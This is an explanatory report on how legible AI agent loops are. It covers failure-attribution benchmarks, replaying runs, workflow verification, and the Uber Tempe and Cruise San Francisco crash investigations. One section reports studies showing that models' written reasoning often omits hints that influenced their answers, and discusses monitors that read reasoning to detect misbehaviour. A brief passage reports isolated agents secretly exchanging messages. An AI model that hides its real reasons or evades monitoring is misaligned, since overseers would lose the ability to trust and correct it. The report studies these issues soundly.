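Suppose the household robot runs a workflow with three yes-or-no questions: whether the mug is dirty, whether it is dishwasher-safe, and whether the dishwasher door is shut. Each answer selects one of two branches, so there are 2³ = 8 paths. An engineer can draw all eight and confirm that a "no" to the second question never leads to the dishwasher. A model may still answer a question wrongly, but the engineer knows what the robot will do with each answer.

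Now suppose the robot runs a loop in which it chooses one of eight tools at each step: look, pick up, put down, open, close, wash by hand, search memory or ask the owner. Over 20 steps, there are 8²⁰ possible sequences (about 10¹⁸), not counting what it does with each tool. The architecture diagram shows all of them as one box with an arrow back to itself.

Most of these sequences are nonsense, such as opening and closing the door ten times, so their number exaggerates the problem. A good model will use only a tiny fraction of them. But the diagram doesn't show which ones, because that depends on the model's weights. To rule out a path in advance, the engineer has to restrict the tools, for example by preventing the "put down" tool from releasing a painted mug inside the dishwasher.

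A diagram can also omit connections that exist. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

Unlike the workflow, the loop can handle situations the designer didn't foresee. If the robot finds a cat asleep in the dishwasher, the workflow has no branch for it, but the loop can ask the owner what to do. Anthropic therefore recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones where nobody can predict how many steps are needed.

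### How common loops are

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, classified 70 open-source agent projects and found that about 60% were loops. Wei first found 340 projects by searching GitHub, published lists of agents and the citations of well-known papers, then removed copies, tutorials, programs that did not take several steps or use tools, and projects with little sign of use or recognition. Two reviewers classified the remaining 70 separately and mostly agreed.

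Wei warns that the choice of projects was subjective and that the survey has not been peer reviewed. The paper gives the number of loops as 42 in one place and 41 in another, but lists 50. Eight of the 50 also appear under another type, and leaving those out gives 42. More seriously, 21 of the 50 have "claw" in their names, as the popular agent OpenClaw does, so some may be variations on one design instead of independent choices. The survey also doesn't count how many people use each project.

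Still, the general finding is plausible because commercial products follow the same pattern. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, finds that the coding agents of four major providers all use a loop that can hand tasks to other agents.

### Can a reader find the step that went wrong?

The run record of a loop shows the one path that the agent took, which the diagram does not show. If the record makes the agent legible, a reader should be able to find the mistake behind a failure by reading the record of that run.

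In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can answer the title's question. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, each for a particular question, and their records have at most ten steps. The other records come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose agents include a web browser and a file reader, and have up to 130 steps.

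Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues define an error as decisive if correcting that one action, and letting the later steps follow from it, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. The labelling took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers before they discussed them.

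GPT-4o then tried to match the labels in three ways: reading the whole record at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it found, and repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
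| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

GPT-4o was much better than chance at naming the agent but barely better than chance at naming the step. On the longest records (93 to 130 steps), its accuracy at naming the step was close to zero with every method. OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1, two early reasoning models, did not consistently do better.

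An inexact diagnosis can still be useful. On the Magentic-One records, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time when it read the whole record. All three methods also correctly identified the web browser as the agent that made decisive errors most often. Diagnoses of many records can therefore help a developer decide which component to improve, even if the diagnosis of any one record is unreliable.

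TRAIL, a 2025 dataset by Darshan Deshpande and colleagues, tests whether a model can find and classify every error in a run record, not only the decisive one. It contains 148 records with 841 errors, and the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

MAST, by Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025), sorts failures into 14 types, derived from 150 records. The types fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), Cemri and colleagues reported that checking failures are also frequent in successful runs. A label of "inadequate checking" may therefore describe a failed run correctly without explaining why it failed.

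### Experts who read the same record

The low scores on Who&When may be partly due to its labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure often has no single correct explanation. If an agent searches the web for a number and gets it wrong, one expert may blame the search terms, while another may think the agent should have calculated the number with a program instead.

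In and colleagues had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 records. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. They then had language models rank the suspicious steps, and scored the rankings against the experts' judgments, with 1 being perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer records and 0.79 on the shorter ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. They conclude that the earlier poor results came largely from the benchmarks' design rather than from weak models.

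A model shouldn't lose all credit for naming a step that one expert in three would also have named. But the question and the scoring changed as well as the labels, so 0.44 can't be compared with 14.2%. Asking for every contributing step leads to more disagreement than asking for the decisive one, and a ranking score gives partial credit.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much better agreement among three people who looked for the critical error in each of 486 failures. On the usual scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for customer-service tasks, with records of about 29 steps, and 0.67 for programming tasks, with about 120. Customer-service agents work under written rules, which probably makes a mistake easier to recognise. Agreement therefore seems to depend heavily on the length of the record and on how clearly the right behaviour is defined.

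Even if three readers agree on which step caused a failure, they can all be wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* points out that researchers define the decisive error by what would have happened after a correction, but usually label it by reading the record. A reader can't tell from the record alone whether a step caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

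### The step that caused the failure

Suppose the owner asks the robot to clean the kitchen. At step 3 the robot searches its memory for the blue mug, finds a note about a white one and writes down that the blue mug is dishwasher-safe. It loads the mug at step 7 and starts the dishwasher at step 9. At step 12 it opens the door and sees that the mug's paint has come off. The error first shows at step 12, but the cause is at step 3, where the record contains only a successful search and a reasonable-looking sentence.

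*Failure as a Process* (2026) distinguishes three moments in a failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent does not recover, and the first visible sign of trouble. In one of its examples, a coding agent makes the decisive error at step 4 and is beyond recovery at step 7, but the first visible sign appears at step 14, when the agent runs a check. For the robot, the three moments come at steps 3, 9 and 12.

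A more reliable way to find the cause is to run the agent again. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, runs from the same point can end differently. The researcher restores the state after step *t*, lets the agent continue *K* times and records the share of successes, *V*(*t*). If the robot saves the paint in nine of ten runs continued after step 2, but in only two of ten after step 3, then step 3 is the main cause of the failure.

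These estimates are noisy. The standard error of *V*(*t*) is √(*V*(1 − *V*)/*K*), which for *V* = 0.5 is 0.16 with ten continuations and still 0.09 with 32. They also require a lot of computation, since testing every step of a 75-step record with only eight continuations per step would take 600 runs.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applied this method to 47 failed runs of a coding agent, each between 40 and 100 steps long. The agent solved the chosen tasks between 25% and 75% of the time, so success was still possible at the start of each run. The decisive step typically came 28% of the way through. In half the runs, the point of no return came within six steps of the decisive one, which leaves little time for a person to intervene. In seven runs, the record contained no explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit. The agent usually just submitted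 a fix that didn't work.

Researchers can also create failures by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then fails, so they know the cause of each failure. Who&When Pro, a successor to the 2025 dataset, contains 12,326 failures made this way, according to *ReCast* (2026). However, *LongRCA Bench* (2026) notes that these records average only 7.5 steps and that people reviewed just 100 of them. An inserted error may also be easier to spot than one that grew out of the agent's own misunderstanding.

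Even re-running an agent does not always identify a single cause of failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sets aside a class of "diffuse" failures, in which no one mistake is decisive. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis if the proposed change improves the outcome in a re-run, but acknowledges that an effective change need not be at the earliest cause. For example, stopping the robot at step 9 would save the mug but would not correct the robot's false belief about it.

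Re-running an agent also requires restoring its surroundings to their earlier state. A coding agent's files are easy to copy, but paint removed from a mug can't be put back, and investigators reconstructing a crash from a car's logs have only one run. Even after finding the decisive step, a developer still doesn't know why the model applied the note about the white mug to the blue one.

### What the agent writes about its reasons

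The run record often contains useful evidence on that question, because many agents write out their reasoning before each action. At step 7 the robot might write, "The note says this mug is dishwasher-safe, so I'll load it." But the model generated that sentence in the same way as any other text, and the computation that picks the next action may use information the sentence doesn't mention.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning omits something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the hint appeared in its written reasoning. It did in 25% of these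 cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the rest, a reader would have found an argument for the answer with no mention of the hint.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that monitors that read a model's reasoning generally detected misbehaviour better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. Reasoning can leave out many influences on the model's behaviour and still reveal more than actions alone, particularly on tasks too hard for the model to do without writing anything down.

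A more ordinary problem in an agent is that the model may not detect its own mistake. The robot's sentence about the mug could accurately explain why it loaded the mug and still mislead the owner, because the belief behind it is false. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* uses model judges to read what an agent writes after its first mistake and record whether it ever acknowledges going wrong, and whether it noticed by itself or only reacted to an error message. Searching records for expressions of doubt won't find mistakes that the agent hasn't noticed.

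An engineer can test a sentence of written reasoning the same way as a sentence in the robot's memory file, by changing it and running the agent again. The result may not hold for the next model, because models can differ in how much their written reasoning reveals. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become less monitorable, so findings about models from 2025 may overstate how much its reasoning reveals.

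### Moving the decisions back into code

If a loop's record is so hard to interpret, a developer might prefer to take the choice of steps away from the model. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, propose that an ordinary program should decide the order of the steps and call the model only for work that needs judgement. Their example is a report on eight web pages. A model in charge of its own loop may fetch the first page twice, forget the fifth or stop too early. A program can't do any of these things:

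```
for page in pages:
    summaries.append(model("Summarise this page", page))
report = model("Write a report", summaries)
```

Qi and colleagues argue that better models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. A model that chooses the right next step 99% of the time gets 20 decisions in a row right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), while the `for` statement gets all 20 right every time.

A reader can tell from these three lines that the model will receive every page exactly once, but not whether a summary is accurate or why the model left something out. The program also doesn't check that the report agrees with the summaries.

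The guarantee is weaker for less predictable tasks. To keep the design flexible, Qi and colleagues allow the program to let the model choose the next stage, and to run open-ended tasks as a loop with a step limit. If the program offers eight choices at each of 20 steps, there are again about 10¹⁸ possible sequences. The program can still enforce the limit and block forbidden actions, but the model again determines the order of the steps. Qi and colleagues concede that a model-driven loop may work better for tasks without a known structure, such as open-ended research.

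They tested their system on OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 86.8% of tasks in at most 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moving control into code. The comparison is with published scores, so the two systems may also differ in their prompts and tools. The step counts also aren't comparable if one step of the program contains several model calls.

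Rosen and Rosen, who work for a company called ThruWire, are more concerned with what each step can see. In their design, which they call execution lineage, each step is a node in a graph. A node must declare its inputs, and it can use only those inputs and the published results of the nodes that feed it. The system gives each node an identity,

*k*_*v* = *h*(*σ*_*v*, *x*_*v*, {*k*_*u*}),

where *σ*_*v* is the node's specification, *x*_*v* stands for its inputs, and the *k*_*u* are the identities of the nodes that feed it. The function *h* combines these into one short code. If nothing that a result depends on has changed, the code stays the same and the system reuses the stored result. If something has changed, the system reruns that node and the nodes that depend on it.

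This restores the bottleneck between components, which a loop lacks. Suppose one node writes the robot's shopping list and another plans the washing-up. A change to the shopping list can't affect the washing-up plan unless the list is a declared input to the second node. In a loop, both would be in the same long conversation, so adding coffee to the list might affect how the robot treats the mugs.

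In an experiment with policy memos, Rosen and Rosen changed a source that had nothing to do with the final memo. Their system left the memo unchanged in every run, while the loops rewrote it and often brought in unrelated material. The design nearly guarantees this result, since a system that doesn't rerun a node can't change its output. Still, the design gives readers a complete list of what could have influenced a result, which a loop's record can't provide. The list doesn't show which of those inputs the model used, or how. Replaying a node returns its stored result without repeating or explaining the computation that produced it. Rosen and Rosen also found that loops remained competitive at writing a polished final answer.

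Wei would restrict agents further. In his proposed design, which he has not built or tested, the plan is a fixed graph that the agent can't alter while it runs. If a step fails, the system has to retry it and then attempt a local repair before a new plan is allowed. A reader of the record would then always know which plan was in force. However, someone has to know the structure of the task beforehand, and Wei accepts that the design is unsuitable for a request such as "investigate the outage and fix whatever is broken".

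### Proving that a workflow fits together

Once the order of steps is explicit, a program can check it before the agent runs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks workflows at three levels using Lean, the proof language in which OpenAI's model wrote its mathematics.

1. **Structure.** Lean checks that the agent can reach every step and that no step reads a value that nothing has produced.
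2. **Meaning.** Each step gets a contract, which consists of conditions that must hold before it and conditions that should hold after it. Lean checks that the earlier steps' contracts supply everything that each step needs.
3. **Actual runs.** After a run, the system checks whether each step met its contract. It uses Lean where it can, ordinary Python programs for some other conditions, and a language model as judge for conditions that exist only in English.

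The proof at the second level assumes, as Wang and colleagues openly state, that the model can produce a result that meets a step's contract if the step's starting conditions hold. Suppose the robot's first step must write a record with the field `dishwasher_safe`, and its second step reads that field. Lean can prove that the field will be there when the second step runs, provided the first step meets its contract, but it can't prove that a painted mug will get the value "false".

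The proof also cannot show that the model will do its job every time. It assumes that each step meets its contract, and when a step doesn't, that assumption is false even though the proof is still correct.

A language model also writes the contracts from the English instructions for each step. Lean can confirm that the pieces fit together but not that they express what the designer meant, as with the faulty definition of a prime number. A person can check the contracts, which takes less time than reading thousands of runs but requires some knowledge of Lean.

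Wang and colleagues had models generate candidate workflows and compared those that passed the check with those that failed. Across five models, the workflows that passed scored 14.80% higher on a set of 50 difficult programming problems and 9.07% higher on 100 questions about AI papers. This suggests that the check finds real faults, but verification itself may not have caused the higher scores, because a model that writes a consistent workflow may also write clearer instructions.

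When a verified workflow fails, the third level helps locate the step that broke its contract. Wang and colleagues used this to have a model revise the workflow, which raised the programming scores by a further 7.47% on average. Locating the step may be easier than in Who&When, because each contract states what the step should achieve. But for conditions written only in English, the system again relies on a model that reads the record.

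A workflow restricts which step comes next, but the model can still choose its own actions within a step. Wang and colleagues note that programming tasks use fairly direct workflows but require the model to explore, debug and edit the code on its own initiative. A step labelled "fix the bug" can therefore contain an agent loop with dozens of tool calls. Lean verifies that the step receives a bug report and is supposed to deliver a fix, but the model chooses the order of everything in between.

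## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

The software in a self-driving car usually repeats a fixed sequence of steps several times a second. After a fatal crash, investigators depend on what each component recorded.

| Component | What it does | What it can log |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds objects in the readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light | When, where and by which sensor it found each object |
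| Classification | Labels each object, for example as a vehicle or a pedestrian | The label and every change to it |
| Tracking | Links successive sightings of an object | Its earlier positions, speed and heading |
| Prediction | Estimates where the object will go | The predicted path and whether it crosses the car's |
| Planning | Chooses the car's own path and speed | The plan and what prompted it |
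| Control | Turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking | The commands and the car's actual speed |

Prediction does roughly the job of the household robot's world model, but it has to anticipate what other people will do.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

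The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The SUV was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
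|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
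| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the wheel |

The SUV hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Some early coverage gives slightly different times. KJZZ (2018), for example, repeated the preliminary report's figures, which put the first detection six seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before.

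### Rules that engineers could read

Whenever the classifier changed an object's label, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. This was a serious loss, because a speed calculated from positions needs at least two of them:

*v* = (*x*_2 − *x*_1) / (*t*_2 − *t*_1).

The measurements in the report allow a rough estimate of how well those positions could have predicted Herzberg's path. She was about 10 feet from the median when radar first detected her. She entered the left through lane, about 20 feet from the median, 1.7 seconds later, so she was walking at nearly 6 feet per second. At that speed, she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in about 2.4 seconds and enter the SUV's lane about 1.5 seconds before the SUV arrived. The log shows her partly in the SUV's lane at that time.

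A program that kept both positions could therefore have predicted the collision 3.9 seconds ahead, when the SUV was 243 feet away. Even within Uber's limits on automatic braking, the SUV needed only about 140 feet to stop.

However, the lost history doesn't fully explain the wrong predictions. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle", so the software had up to a second of history. Herzberg moved roughly 6 feet sideways in that time, yet the software kept predicting she would travel along the left lane. It gave each labelled vehicle or bicycle a goal, normally to follow its lane, and this goal apparently outweighed her sideways movement. The NTSB notes that prediction used many factors beyond those in its timeline, but doesn't explain how the software weighed them.

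Under another rule, the software did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB lists the missing goal among the reasons for the wrong prediction. But as the report describes the rule, it applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians, and the software never gave Herzberg that label. Correcting this fault alone would probably not have saved her.

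The software's emergency rules explain the car's behavior in the final second. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

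The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and the SUV traveled about 60 feet before the delay ended. Even then, the software would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded the alarm and planned a gentle slowdown instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

Each of these rules can be stated in a sentence or two, and engineers could change them individually. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's history when the object's label changed, and it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road at any point. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even when this could only make a collision less severe.

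Uber could have found these faults before the crash. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the company trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, but it kept a rule that did not account for this.

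### Why the labels kept changing

The log shows when the classifier changed its label for Herzberg, but not why. In its account of the data, the NTSB says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because she was crossing N. Mill Avenue at a location without a crosswalk". This explanation confuses two components. The rule about crosswalks affected the goals the software assigned to pedestrians, and nothing in the report shows that it affected the labels.

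The report's analysis section says that the system could identify pedestrians, and that it failed because identifying objects is difficult in general. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the classifier's output was "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact and "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds.

One plausible guess is that a person walking beside a bicycle looked partly like a cyclist and partly like something rare in the classifier's training data. Engineers could have tested this by editing the bicycle out of the recorded sensor data and running the old classifier again. They could also have tested the NTSB's first explanation by adding a crosswalk to the map where she was crossing. The NTSB report describes neither experiment.

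Uber ran a newer, September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but the new version contained other changes besides the corrected rules, so the test doesn't show why the old classifier misclassified her. The test also covered only one crash, which the engineers already knew about.

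The report doesn't describe how Uber built the classifier, though it mentions machine learning as part of developing such systems, and a trained network is the usual choice. If Uber used one, engineers could not repair it the way they could repair the other faults. If they delete a one-second delay, they know that no future emergency will trigger it. After retraining a classifier on pictures of people pushing bicycles, they still have to measure how often it fails on them, and it may fail on a wheelchair or a shopping trolley instead.

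Uber's change to the tracking rule was valuable partly because it didn't require anyone to solve this problem. If the software keeps a record of an object's steady movement towards the car's lane, it can predict a collision even while the object's label changes. Engineers can make a car safer this way without understanding its classifier, provided that the classifier's errors pass through a rule they control.

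### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It did not name the software as the probable cause. According to records, the phone was streaming a television show. She had put it at the bottom of the centre console, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

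The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. In autumn 2017, it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two.

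Uber had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during self-driving, partly because their radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated the crash with these systems switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests a simpler system already in the car might have saved her life.

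The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The state had no process for reviewing the safety of a company's tests before they began.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green criticizes the NTSB for naming the operator as the probable cause and treating Uber as merely a contributor. He argues that the car's repeated uneventful trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable. The NTSB's evidence supports much of this. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the report cites research showing that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in automated systems. She broke a clear rule against using a phone, but Uber had designed its emergency response around an attentive operator, and the software's one-second delay made sense only if that person was ready to brake.

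### What the intermediate records added

The detection log shows that radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. In the video from the forward-facing cameras, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. If investigators had received only the sensor recordings and the car's speed and steering commands, they might have concluded from the video that the car had failed to detect her in the dark until it was too late.

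The speed data could have been even more misleading. The SUV slowed from nearly 45 mph to 39 before the operator touched the brake because, 3.6 seconds before impact, the planner had generated a plan to slow down for a right turn at the next intersection. Without the planner's record, investigators might have looked for a fault in the brakes or mistaken the slowdown for a weak attempt to avoid Herzberg.

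The Volvo's factory-fitted modules stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data, mostly about the vehicle's motion. The module for Volvo's collision-avoidance systems recorded nothing about their operation because Uber's software had switched those systems off.

Investigators used the records passed between components to narrow the problem down. Detection had worked well enough to find an object in the road. Classification was wrong from the start, prediction then gave the object the wrong path, and the planner did not determine that braking was needed until 1.2 seconds before impact. Only the classification error lacked an adequate explanation.

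Raw sensor recordings can sometimes make up for missing intermediate records. Uber's system labels objects, so engineers who have kept the exact version of the software can run it on the recordings and see which labels it produces. A single network trained to go from sensor readings to steering might repeat the fatal decision in a replay without producing any label for Herzberg. When a driving system has fewer interfaces, investigators therefore depend more on experiments with the network itself.

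Even with Uber's system, outsiders needed the company's help to read the record, as they later would in reconstructing the 2023 Cruise collision in San Francisco. Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the data and, on request, a playback of the sensor readings, from which investigators built their timeline. An Uber executive also belonged to the group that examined the automation. Investigators checked the car's recorded motion against data from Volvo's separate modules, and the two agreed. They could not check the labels or predicted paths this way because those existed only in Uber's data.

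## The 2023 Cruise collision in San Francisco

In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi severely injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. The most detailed public account of the collision came from Cruise, whereas a government agency led the investigation in Tempe.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on with her underneath. She survived. Cruise (2024) released two reports in a January filing to a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported on the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical root causes. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and criticised some of their conclusions.

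### Seventeen seconds

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car was waiting at a red light with nobody on board. A Nissan with a human driver was to its left. The light turned green and both cars pulled away. On the far side of the intersection, a pedestrian began to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

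The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
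| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It registers a problem with its wheels and begins to stop | |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 mph |

The Nissan's driver fled.

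### The collision that the planner ignored

The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian and labeled her correctly for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. While she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car more than doubled its speed because a trained network predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was right, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Exponent describes the network only as an "end-to-end deep learning-based prediction model" and doesn't explain how it reached its predictions.

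About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. Comparing the two predictions could have revealed the danger nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her. According to Exponent, the planner checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, but not whether the two would conflict with each other. This explains why the planner did nothing, but not why it lacked such a check.

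Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted when the Nissan did. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided the collision entirely. At the moment the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was still about 77 feet (23.4 metres) from the point of contact, judging by the published speeds. To stop within a distance *d* from a speed *v*, a car has to slow down at a rate of

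*v*² / (2*d*) = 7.9² / (2 × 23.4) ≈ 1.3 m/s².

This is less than a third of the car's average braking after the impact, so there was time to spare even with some delay in the brakes. No time was left once she landed in the car's lane, which was the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. Exponent's view that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and more than a second to brake.

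### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

Within a second of the first collision, the Cruise car began to lose track of the pedestrian. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. The published analysis does not explain why the tracker had trouble with a person tumbling over a car. Koopman objects that a car should not "forget" someone whom another vehicle has just hit a few feet away.

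The Cruise car braked anyway because it detected that something was occupying the space ahead, a fallback that did not need a label. The collision detector did not need one either, since it treated everything other than motor vehicles and large objects as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Exponent found that changes of label, which had been disastrous in Tempe, had no effect on what the Cruise car did after the impact.

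The collision detector used the tracker's last location for the pedestrian to determine which side of the car had been hit. She was lying low in front of the car, largely hidden from the lidar sensors that the detector relied on. They picked up only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracker therefore placed her beside the car, and the detector recorded a side impact. Exponent explains this error better than any other in the sequence, identifying the faulty input, its cause and how the detector used it.

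A fixed rule then determined the response. For a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed in place. For a side collision, which counted as less severe, it made an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to the edge of the road. Koopman considers this poor design wherever the impact was, because the car moved by itself after hitting a presumed person. He thinks it should at least have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff.

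The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was even under the wrong rule. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and searched for another. Exponent reports the mislabelling but does not explain how it got into the map.

### What stopped the car

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side the whole time she was underneath. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them, and Exponent doesn't say why. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that, when the car began to pull over, its software no longer retained the information that it had just run over a presumed pedestrian.

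The car stopped because its wheels were rotating out of step. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, which triggered the traction control 3.8 seconds after impact. The left rear wheel's rotation then diverged from that of the others, and at 5.8 seconds a malfunction monitor put the car into a "degraded state". Exponent writes that this caused an immediate stop. Koopman notes that the definition of the degraded state calls for slowing down gradually, which fits the fact that the car took another three seconds to stop. Without the monitor, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

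No component registered that a person was under the car. Someone who saw only the last log entries might have looked for a damaged wheel, but Exponent found no evidence that faulty hardware contributed.

Exponent explained the planner, the collision detector, the stopping rule and the wheel monitor by describing what each one checked. For the prediction network, the loss of tracking and the failure to detect the person under the car, its published text mostly describes outputs. This resembles the pattern in Tempe, but the comparison is uncertain because Cruise had the published copy heavily redacted to protect confidential business information. The redacted passages may contain some of the missing explanations, so an outsider can't tell whether nobody understood a component or Cruise preferred not to discuss it.

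### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the remedy as an update to the collision detection subsystem and states that, with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. The form's field for the cause of the defect is marked "NR", for "not reported", but elsewhere the form attributes the problem to the detector's mistaken finding of a lateral collision.

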